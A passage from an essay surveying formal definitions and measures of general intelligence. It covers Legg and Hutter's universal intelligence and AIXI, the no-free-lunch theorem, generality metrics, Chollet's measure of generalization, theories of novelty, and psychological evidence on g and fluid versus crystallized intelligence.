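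The equation can rank some agents even without exact scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has little weight. A simple program that records which actions earned rewards after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit basic regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much better than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling signals from the human senses.

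AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works out the possible futures in each and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because it needs exact values of K and an impossible amount of calculation. Legg and Hutter do not think this makes AIXI less intelligent, and they call it either superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Xu and Wang think resource limits do belong in the definition, so AIXI has no intelligence on Xu's measure.

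*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still uses the theory. It places human-level AGI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends in "Universal AI".

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Someone who distrusts Occam's razor might prefer to weight all tasks equally. This works for a short list of tasks, but if the list contains every possible task, equal weights give every agent the same score. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a result of this kind. Averaged over all possible problems, every method of searching for the best solution does equally well, including blind guessing. Related theorems apply to methods of learning.

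A small example shows why. A lamp is either on or off in each of four minutes, which allows 16 possible sequences. Two programs take the first three minutes as input and predict the fourth. One predicts that the lamp will stay as it is, and the other that it will switch. Whatever happens in the first three minutes, one of the 16 sequences continues with the lamp on and another with it off. Each program is therefore right about exactly 8 of the 16 sequences, and so is any other program.

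The tie breaks when some sequences count for more than others. Suppose the lamp never switches more than once in the four minutes, which leaves 8 sequences. The program that predicts no change is correct for 6 of them, and its rival is correct for 2. If the lamp instead tended to switch every minute, the rival would be correct more often.

The theorem therefore shows that breadth always depends on a chosen weighting of tasks, not that general intelligence is impossible. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that any claim of general learning ability presupposes a structured set of tasks, even if unstated. When critics cite the theorem, Legg and Hutter reply that it assumes equal weights, which they do not use.

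There is also a good argument that equal weights are wrong for the world we live in. In *I.G*, a set of notes on measuring generality, Hernández-Orallo (2018) observes that animals and computers learn, which they could not do if every outcome were equally likely. Physical laws, plants and animals all produce patterns. This justifies unequal weights, but not Legg and Hutter's in particular. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Other options include weighting by economic value, as in OpenAI's charter, or assigning equal shares, as in *A Definition of AGI*.

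Legg and Hutter's weighting also makes their measure narrower than it looks, because an agent could fail in nearly every environment in the set and still score well. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost all of an agent's score. Hernández-Orallo similarly says that a few tasks take up most of the weight.

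### Dependence on the reference machine

The weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess would describe chess in a few bits, whereas another might need thousands. For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters, because a program in one language can run in another with the addition of a fixed interpreter, which changes K by at most a constant number of bits.

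In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, K is an exponent, so if the interpreter is 300 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^300. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and they found that natural choices of machine did not much affect the order of the simple agents they used as examples.

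In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They start with any policy that a computer can follow, such as always choosing the same action, and construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but a single departure sends the agent to a state they call "hell", where it never receives any reward again.

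An AIXI that uses these weights will stick to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never finds out whether the threat is real, because it would have to risk hell to check. A suitable choice of reference machine can also bring the original AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

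The result relies on a contrived machine that nobody would choose, and it does not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems very differently. However, excluding contrived machines on principle requires a definition of a natural machine, and attempts to define one have not succeeded. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a short program on some standard machine be able to simulate the chosen machine, but somebody must still choose the standard machine.

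Choosing the weights means judging which tasks matter, even if one does so by choosing a programming language. Two people who both accept the breadth definition can therefore disagree about which of two systems is broader without either being wrong.

### Separating breadth from ability

An average score also doesn't show how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose two programs attempt each of ten tasks many times. One always succeeds at four tasks and always fails at the other six, and the other succeeds 40 percent of the time at every task. Both have an average score of 0.4, although the first is a specialist and the second is a generalist.

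Unequal weights can favour either program. The specialist scores 0.7 if its four tasks carry 70 percent of the total weight and 0.1 if they carry 10 percent. The generalist scores 0.4 in both cases.

The standard deviation measures evenness directly, by showing how far the scores typically lie from their average. It is 0.49 for the specialist and zero for the generalist. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, uses entropy instead. For every combination of an environment, a goal and a period of time, he calculates how well the agent does for the resources it uses. He multiplies each result by the importance of the combination, so he too has to choose weights for environments and goals. He then rescales the weighted results so that they add up to 1. The agent's "intellectual breadth" is the entropy of these shares, which is highest when they are all equal. If all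 ten tasks matter equally and use the same resources, the specialist's breadth is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the generalist's is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Goertzel intends breadth to be largely independent of ability, so a program that succeeded at every task only 1 percent of the time would also get 3.3 bits.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, object to measuring generality only by how evenly an agent performs across tasks. Tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent with limited resources should do better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Counting fields of knowledge doesn't solve this, because the count depends on how the examiner groups the tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that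 level is.

To measure this, they plot an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h. Capability is the area under the curve:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then multiply each success rate by its difficulty and add up the results, which gives a larger total when more of the successes are on hard tasks:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

The last step compares the two:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

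If an agent succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 and fails at everything harder, its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. An agent that succeeds half the time at every difficulty up to 10 has the same capability, but its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1. On this scale, zero means success does not depend on difficulty, and a negative number means the agent does worse on easier tasks than on harder ones.

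The ranking of the two programs now depends on *which* four tasks the specialist can do. The table assumes that the ten tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average with 70 percent of the weight on the specialist's four tasks | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Average with 10 percent of the weight on those tasks | 0.10 | 0.40 |
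| Standard deviation (lower is more even) | 0.49 | 0 |
| Entropy (higher is broader) | 2 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Spread if those tasks are the four easiest (lower is more general) | 0 | 4.9 |
| Spread if those tasks are the four hardest | 6.9 | 4.9 |

The "specialist" is perfectly general, though weak, if its four tasks are the easiest, and as far from general as a program with its capability can be if they are the hardest. The standard deviation and the entropy are the same in both cases.

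### Generality in humans, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to existing and new test results. The measure can also describe one person, animal or program, unlike the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores, which describes a population. The table gives the average generality in seven of their tests, on the scale from −1 to +1, and the correlation between generality and capability.

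| Test | Test-takers | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best route through a maze | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Completing series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognizing distorted images | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
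| Video games | 23 AI systems, with a human reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Primate cognition battery | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The individual results show that high capability does not always come with high generality. Two letter-series programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most people, because they solved some hard series but failed on easy ones with a different pattern. About 13 percent of the people who attempted the mazes did worse on the easier ones. Most of the rats remembered odours about as well whether they had few or many to remember, which casts doubt on the idea that their memory has a fixed capacity and fails beyond it.

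In image recognition, people were both the most general and the most capable. People and macaques consistently recognised the least distorted images, but none of the neural networks did. The high correlation between generality and capability in this test may partly be an artefact of the images' narrow range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of 2021. On at least one benchmark, however, simple learning algorithms were about as capable as people and more general.

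In most of the tests, more capable individuals were not less general. This is evidence, though only within each test, against the claim that a system must always give up breadth to become very good at something.

The averages are not comparable across tests. For the mazes, letters, images and odours, the researchers derived difficulty from the tasks themselves, such as the size of a maze or the number of odours. For the last three rows, they derived it from how other test-takers or a reference group performed. Tasks that most test-takers fail then count as hard, which tends to make the group look general.

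Generality also depends on which tasks are in the test. Programs at a 2005 computer chess championship had an average generality of 0.73, because they usually beat the weaker opponents and lost to the stronger ones. The tasks in this test were chess opponents, so a program that can only play chess can score very high. To test the breadth definition, an examiner would need tasks from many fields and a scale of difficulty that applies to all of them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal scale may be possible but leave it to future research.

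### Does a measure over all environments include unforeseen problems?

Legg and Hutter's set E contains every computable environment with bounded rewards, including those no developer has imagined. An agent that did well in every environment would also do well in the unforeseen ones, so the breadth definition, taken to its limit, might seem to contain the unforeseen-problem definition.

No agent does well in every environment, and an agent can get a high score by doing well mainly in the simplest ones, because they carry most of the weight. These are also the easiest environments for developers to foresee. If an examiner tests an agent on environments in order from the shortest program to the longest, developers can prepare it for the first ones. Legg and Hutter noted that the agent itself might also learn the order of the tests, and they suggested resetting it between environments.

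Their measure also ignores where an ability came from. In response to Block's lookup machine, they write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers. If the two perform equally well, they get the same score, even if developers worked out every answer in the table. Under the unforeseen-problem definition, it matters whether the agent or its developers solved the problems.

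In practice, a high score would still be some evidence about the source of the ability, because a system that stored a separate, unrelated solution for every task would, like Block's machine, be too large to build if the solutions were long enough. By Hernández-Orallo's formula, such a system needs about 40 million bits (5 megabytes) if the shortest solutions are up to 20 bits long, but about 2.5 × 10^32 bits if they are up to 100 bits long. This reasoning does not apply to a short list of tasks, which is all that any actual test contains.

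Universal intelligence does give credit for adapting within an environment. An agent starts each environment without being told the rules, so it collects more reward if it learns them quickly. However, the formula scores each environment separately, from the beginning. The forgetful machine described earlier, which returns to its original state after every problem, would not score lower for forgetting.

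In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) raise the deeper objection that general intelligence begins with identifying or forming the problem to be solved. In Legg and Hutter's framework, every environment comes with rewards, so somebody has in effect defined the problem before the agent arrives. The warehouse robot fits the framework if delivering parcels earns a reward, because the flood is then an obstacle to a goal it already has. A scientist who notices that a question is worth asking is harder to fit in, because no one has yet specified what would count as success.

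A measure over all environments can therefore include unforeseen problems without distinguishing them from foreseen ones. The equation has no term for the developers, and two agents that behave identically get the same score even if their histories differ. To tell such agents apart, a measure needs a term for what each agent started with, as Chollet's formula has for a system's priors and experience.

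## Mathematical measures of handling the unforeseen

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce as much of it as they like. They can write the solution into the system, or supply so much training data that the system rarely meets anything unfamiliar. He gives the example of a program that stores every situation it has seen with a good response, and treats each new situation like the most similar one in storage. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game and still be almost useless at anything else. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years of simulated play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

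Unlike Legg and Hutter's equation, Chollet's measure subtracts credit for both kinds of purchase.

### Degrees of generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and Chollet distinguishes two kinds by whose earlier situations count. In *system-centric* generalization, the situation is new to the system. In *developer-aware* generalization, it is new to both the system and its developers. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes a program with fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. The program has not processed any photographs, so all thousand are new to it. A test of developer-aware generalization has to use photographs that the engineer has not seen either.

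Chollet also grades how far a system can generalize:

- **No generalization.** The system faces no uncertainty. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation belongs here, and so does a sorting program that someone has proved correct for every list.
- **Local generalization.** The system handles new cases of a familiar kind after seeing many examples, as an image classifier does with new photographs of cats and dogs.
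- **Broad generalization.** The system handles a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that its creators could not have foreseen. An example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
- **Extreme generalization.** The system handles entirely new tasks, in an unknown range of fields, that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were living things.

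Local generalization covers what an earlier section called unforeseen instances. Broad generalization is the first level that includes unforeseen kinds of problem. At each higher level, a system handles tasks that are more varied and less like its experience, so the scale combines novelty with breadth. Chollet calls extreme generalization "general intelligence".

By Choi's criterion, the sorting program generalizes because one fixed description covers every list. Chollet requires uncertainty as well as a range of inputs, so by his definition a program with a guaranteed method for every possible input does not generalize.

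### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the *skill program* it produces, which is a frozen set of abilities for one task. For example, a training algorithm is a learning system, and the finished chess network is its skill program. During training, the system meets situations, responds to them and gets feedback. An examiner then tests the final skill program on new situations. The skill program has skill, but only the learning system has intelligence. Chollet defines this intelligence as:

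I = average over tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- **The scope** is the set of tasks over which the examiner measures intelligence.
- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and **ω** is the value that the examiner places on reaching it.
- **C** is a *curriculum*, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system to the required skill, and **p(C)** is the probability of each. A system that succeeds only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.
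- **GD** is the task's *generalization difficulty*.
- **P** is the system's *priors*, the relevant information it has before training.
- **E** is its *experience*, the relevant information it receives during training.

Chollet defines the last three using Kolmogorov complexity. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input, and "solution" means the shortest program that reaches the required skill.

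GD = K(solution | training solution, initial system) / K(solution)

The *training solution* is the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the real solution that remains unexplained given that program and everything the system started with. Chollet illustrates this with labelled points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The training solution can therefore lack information needed for new situations.

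P = [K(solution) − K(solution | initial system)] / K(solution)

The measure of priors ranges from 0, when the initial system contains nothing useful for the task, to 1, when it contains the whole solution. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to this value.

E = Σ [K(solution | system now) − K(solution | system now, new data)] / K(solution)

At each step of training, this sum adds the information about the solution that the new data offers and the system does not yet have. Repeated content adds nothing for a fast learner, which has already absorbed it, but is counted repeatedly for a slow learner. In Chollet's example, if one system learns all it needs in ten steps and another takes a hundred, the formula counts ten steps for the first and all hundred for the second.

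### Ten examples or ten thousand

Suppose the solution to a new task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 100 bits of it, so their priors are 0.1. Both learn from the same ten examples. Together, those 100 bits and a program that merely fits the examples leave 500 bits of the solution unexplained, so the generalization difficulty is 0.5.

The fast system learns all it can from each example the first time it sees it. If each of the ten examples provides 40 bits about the solution, the system's experience is 400 bits, or 0.4. The slow system has to go through the same ten examples 1,000 times, for a total of 10,000 showings. It absorbs so little each time that much of the content is still new to it on the next pass. If each showing provides 20 bits on average, its experience is 200,000 bits, or 200. Both systems reach the same skill, but the slow one scores about 400 times lower.

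Now suppose the fast system's developers install a complete solution before training. The table omits the few bits needed to find that solution inside the system and gives the skill a value (ω × θ) of 1.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Fast learner with a built-in solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
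| Experience | 0.4 | 200 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The system with the built-in solution needs no examples and gets the lowest score, although it would do best on Legg and Hutter's measure. Its low score comes mostly from the numerator, which includes generalization difficulty. Chollet also gives a simpler, system-centric version of generalization difficulty that leaves out the initial system. With that version, the system with the built-in solution would still score about 0.5, or 200 times the slow learner's score.

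### How breadth returns

A system could get an excellent score on one task and be unable to learn any other. Chollet accounts for this by averaging over a scope of tasks, so his measure of handling novelty also depends on breadth. If the scope contains ten equally valuable tasks, a system that scores 1 on one of them and cannot learn the rest averages 0.1. The same system would average 1 if the scope contained only the task it can learn.

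An average over the tasks each system can learn would therefore favor specialists. For a fair comparison, Chollet requires every system to be able to learn every task in a shared scope to the same level of skill. The score then ranks only systems broad enough to meet this requirement. This supports Xu's view that solving unforeseen problems is not sufficient for general intelligence, since even a measure designed around novelty cannot identify it until someone has chosen a wide scope.

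Chollet acknowledges that the choice of scope is subjective. He chooses tasks that matter to people and rejects universal scales, because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. For instance, people can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the *longest* route. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* describes its proposal as closest to Chollet's, but rejects people as the benchmark, because systems that learn through self-play or simulation can surpass people without imitating them.

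### New to the developers or new to the system

Chollet's verbal definition of developer-aware generalization requires that the developers have not encountered the situation the system faces. But his formula has no term for what the developers know. It counts only what the initial system contains, whether or not anyone put it there knowingly.

This difference matters for models that learn from vast amounts of text, because no developer has read more than a small part of that text. Suppose a user gives a language model an obscure puzzle from a 1930s magazine. None of the developers has heard of it, but the training data included a scan of the magazine with the solution printed at the back. So the puzzle is new to the developers but not to the system. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations.

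| | New to the system | Familiar to the system |
|---|---|---|
| **New to the developers** | The flood that the warehouse robot bridged | The magazine puzzle |
| **Familiar to the developers** | An exam question that the developers wrote and kept out of the training data | A tax form for which the office program has a routine |

Taken literally, the unforeseen-problem definition covers both examples in the top row, because it refers only to what the developers foresaw. Goertzel's wording, which *The Start Button Problem* (2025) includes in a table of definitions, also refers only to what a system's creators anticipated. But a model that recalls the magazine's solution has not solved the puzzle, just as Block's machine does not think of a reply when it plays back a recording. To exclude such cases, the definition must require problems that are new to both the developers and the system, which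 is what Xu and Ren asked for. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also recommends testing models on problems they have never seen "in training or development".

Someone could defend the literal wording by arguing that developers who choose a body of text predetermine everything in it, including the parts they never read, but "foreseen" would then mean "present in the training data". The magazine puzzle would not count as unforeseen in this sense, which describes the system's experience rather than anyone's foresight.

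Requiring that the developers did not foresee a problem is mainly a safeguard against hidden help. Developers who know a problem may shape a system to suit it, even if they never show the system the problem. Their knowledge alone does not discredit the system's solution, just as a student who solves an exam question that her teacher already knows has still solved it herself. If an examiner could measure exactly what a system started with, it would no longer matter what the developers knew.

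For living things, Chollet replaces the developers' experience with evolutionary history. Nobody designed these organisms, so every problem they face would otherwise count as unforeseen. Under this definition, learning linear algebra is an unforeseen problem for a person because it played no part in human evolution, but finding food is not one for a slime mould, since its ancestors did the same.

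### Theories of novelty in open worlds

A puzzle that differs from a familiar one only in its numbers is hardly new, so a test also needs a standard for how different a problem must be. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, approaches this by classifying the ways in which an environment can change. He imagines an underwater vehicle, built for shallow coastal waters, that enters an unfamiliar region. Strange kelp fouls its propellers, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. The vehicle has to detect that its knowledge no longer fits, work out which part is wrong and repair that part, using limited experience and before its surroundings change again. Langley distinguishes four kinds of change:

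- **Space and time:** currents speed up or reverse.
- **Structures:** new species or types of vehicle appear.
- **Processes:** a new physical mechanism starts to operate, such as hailstorms.
- **Constraints:** natural laws, social rules or other agents' goals change.

He proposes plotting a system's performance over time and marking each change on the plot. The curve should dip after a change and recover as the system adapts. Examiners can then measure how long the system takes to detect each change and how quickly it improves afterwards.

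Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, object that any theory that generates novelties in this way is incomplete, because a list of worlds and the transformations between them is itself a closed world. Their own framework recognizes novelty without having to generate it. It uses a record of every state of the world that the system has experienced, and a function D that measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. A new state w′ is novel if:

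min D(w, w′) > δ, over every state w in the record

A state is novel if it differs from every earlier state in the record by more than a threshold, δ. The record is separate from the system's memory, so a state does not become novel again when the system forgets it.

Boult and colleagues apply a similar test to what the system observes, and they consider the system's own judgement of what is new separately. For Langley's vehicle, a chemical that damages the batteries but registers on no sensor would be an *imperceptible* novelty. A sensor glitch in familiar water would be a *faux* novelty. If the vehicle's sensors picked up a new kind of kelp but the vehicle treated it as the usual kind, that would be an *ignored* novelty. According to *NovelGym* (2024), novelty can also depend on a robot's equipment. Flipping a room's layout is a novelty for a robot that assumes a fixed layout, but may not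 be for one that scans the room with lasers.

Boult and colleagues tested a program that moves a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program predicted the result of each push with physical equations that it could not revise. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the length of the pole made its predictions wrong but did not harm its performance. A steady sideways force did harm it, and the harm grew as the force moved further from the value the program assumed. A program can therefore succeed in a new world without adapting, because its old behaviour may still work. In Chollet's terms, a task that the old behaviour still solves has little or no generalization difficulty.

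Neither theory includes a record of what the developers have encountered, but Boult and colleagues' test could include one. A problem would be new to both the system and its developers if it differed enough from everything in their two records. A language model's record would include its training data, so the magazine puzzle would count as familiar. The objection to closed lists is also weaker when an examiner keeps the list secret, because a change the examiner planned can still be one that the tested system's developers did not foresee.

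### Measuring priors and experience

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) adds that no computable function approximates it to within a fixed distance. He also shows that generalization difficulty, a ratio of two complexities, depends heavily on the programming language, as do Legg and Hutter's weights. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where both complexities are a million bits greater, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

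Gurevich accepts that a carefully chosen language could in principle avoid this problem. He also doubts that Chollet's approach depends on the formalism, which he thinks can serve as motivation. Choi defends such measures more strongly, treating Kolmogorov complexity as an ideal that real examiners approximate. These replies preserve the concepts of priors and experience but do not provide a score for any particular model.

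The practical problem is worse for large models, because an examiner would have to find out how much of the training data bears on the task, including indirect help from related problems. Counting that data as experience instead of priors doesn't help, because both lower the score in the formula. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing those priors explicitly, which is why he intended his ARC puzzles to require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after. A person and a language model do not have similar priors, so their scores are hard to compare even on these puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that this approach is hard to satisfy by accumulating training data, but risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

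In small artificial worlds, researchers can control exactly how much of a task is new to the system. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds tasks from combinations of rules and sets their difficulty by choosing which rules, and how many, to withhold from training. Its three easiest levels test local generalization, and its hardest is a small step towards broad generalization. This control is possible because the researchers wrote all the rules, which makes the world closed in Xu's sense. The environments where generalization is easiest to measure are therefore the least informative about open environments.

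Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, traces the subjectivity to the assumption, shared by Chollet and by Legg and Hutter, that intelligence is a property of software alone. The same software can succeed or fail depending on its hardware and surroundings, so Bennett assesses all three together. On his definition, one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and more. This comparison needs no weights, but it cannot rank two systems if each can do something the other can't. Because it compares ranges of tasks, this measure of adaptability also depends on breadth.

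### Efficiency and generality

Even a perfect measure of efficiency might not measure generality. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) puts capability and efficiency on separate axes, because a system can be highly capable but inefficient, or efficient but narrow. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the range of concepts a system can handle at one time from its ability to switch to a new set, and treats efficiency as valuable only as a means to both.

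Experiments confirm that one AI system can learn more efficiently than another but end up less skilled. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measured how much AI models improved at chess, Go and Hex for each $1,000 spent on learning. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000, against 57 for Claude Fable 5, but Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play. These figures depend on the companies' prices and on how the researchers fitted the learning curves, and they do not account for what each model already knew. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that solve ARC puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

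Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises three objections to equating intelligence with efficient learning. Children learn faster than adults in many respects, so this definition would imply that intelligence declines with age. "Learning" also means different things for people and machines. Finally, learning curves can cross, so one student may be quicker up to 90 percent of the material and another quicker after that.

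Chollet's fixed skill threshold answers the point about crossing curves, but the ranking then depends on which threshold the examiner chooses. The objection about children is stronger against his formula than Chen makes it. If an adult and a child learn a task equally well from the same amount of experience, the adult scores lower because the adult started with more relevant knowledge. A defender can reply that the formula measures the ability to acquire knowledge rather than knowledge already held. Measuring that ability is a reasonable research goal, but defining intelligence this way departs from common usage. Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one.

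Efficiency matters for unforeseen problems because they rarely come with thousands of examples. Langley notes that learning methods that need millions of trials are impractical for a physical machine without a simulator. The underwater vehicle would lose its propellers before it could learn from 10,000 encounters with the kelp. A system therefore has to learn efficiently enough to handle the problem in time. But it doesn't follow that a system that learns from five examples is more general than one that needs ten, if both learn in time and can handle the same range of problems.

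Chollet's formula also omits lasting improvement. For simplicity, he assumes that a system returns to its initial state before each new task, so the forgetful machine described earlier would score no lower for forgetting. He says that others could extend the definitions to lifelong learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests lasting improvement with a stream of ARC puzzles over 200 rounds. It measures whether a system retains a skill until a similar task returns, and whether its experience helps with similar tasks that are new to it. A system that only memorized its answers would improve on the repeated tasks but not on the new ones. Systems generalized better to unseen tasks when more simultaneous users supplied more varied training data.

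## Evidence from human and animal intelligence

Most people who talk about general intelligence think that humans have it, so one way to test Xu's claim is to see whether any humans have breadth without the ability to handle new problems, or that ability without breadth. If somebody completely lost one of the two, kept the other and still seemed generally intelligent, then the one they lost would not be necessary for general intelligence.

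### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test, for example, is probably also better than average at arithmetic and at rotating shapes in their head. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to summarize what the scores have in common as a single number for each person, known as the general factor, or *g*.

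Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) write in *The evolution of general intelligence* that *g* explains about 40 percent of the variance in human test scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 percent. At 40 percent, a typical test has a correlation with *g* of about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. The remaining variance comes from narrower abilities, such as verbal skill, and from factors specific to each test. The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) reanalysed other researchers' data and found the factor in 94 of 97 data sets, according to Utah Valley University.

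*g* describes how people differ, not how many tasks they can do. If a thousand people had exactly the same abilities, their scores would not vary and researchers could not find *g*, however much each person could do. If researchers installed the office program from the first section on a thousand computers of different speeds and timed each computer on all its jobs, the fastest computers would finish first on almost every job. This would produce a very strong *g*, although no copy of the program could do anything its programmers had not provided for. This is why Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure generality separately. *g* can also weaken while people's scores rise. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened.

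A correlation across people does not show that each person has a single mechanism for general intelligence. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, compare *g* with birth weight. Differences in birth weight may contribute to later differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival. A researcher who could not weigh babies could therefore infer a common factor from those outcomes, but birth weight is not a mechanism inside a person. They also quote Arthur Jensen, a prominent researcher on *g*, who pointed out that psychologists could in theory study intelligence in one person but could never have discovered *g* that way.

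Burkart and colleagues describe an alternative account in which a child's mental abilities start out independent and then help one another develop. For example, better reading might make it easier to learn arithmetic. This would produce the same positive correlations even if there were no general ability. A person's breadth could therefore come from one ability that applies everywhere or from many abilities that developed together, and we cannot tell which from the correlations alone.

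### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Raymond Cattell's mid-twentieth-century distinction between *fluid* and *crystallized* intelligence is closer to the two definitions of general intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, for example by working out which shape completes an unfamiliar pattern. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use acquired knowledge and skill, including vocabulary, numeracy and professional expertise. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that many tasks require both.

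The widely used Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranges human abilities in three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid and crystallized intelligence in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. John Carroll's contribution drew on more than 460 data sets. *A Definition of AGI* bases its AGI score on this model. Some psychologists argue that fluid intelligence and *g* are the same.

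Neither of Cattell's abilities exactly matches the corresponding definition of general intelligence. A lawyer could have a lot of crystallized intelligence in one field and little in others, which is depth rather than breadth. The puzzles in a fluid intelligence test are new to the test-taker but not to the psychologists who wrote them, so in Chollet's terms they test system-centric generalization.

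The two abilities usually go together. In a study of 60 younger and older adults, *Fluid cognitive ability is a resource for successful emotion regulation* found an association of 0.51 between them. Cattell's explanation was that people use their fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge and skills. If he was right, people can do many tasks largely because they can handle new problems. Burkart and colleagues think there is considerable evidence for this theory, but a more recent test did not support it. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German students in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Students' fluid intelligence at the start did not significantly predict how much their crystallized intelligence changed, though a year may be too short for the effect to show.

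Fluid intelligence tends to decline from early or middle adulthood, while crystallized intelligence tends to grow and then stays fairly stable until late in life. In the study of 60 adults, older age was associated with much lower fluid ability (a standardized coefficient of −0.89) but no significant difference in crystallized ability (−0.08). *Cognition in Healthy Aging* describes a similar pattern among 1,191 people who took tests that the US Army had used in the First World War. Age made little difference to their general knowledge but more to their ability to continue a series of numbers. Both studies compared younger people with older ones instead of following the same people over time, so generational differences, such as in schooling, could account for part of the age differences they found.

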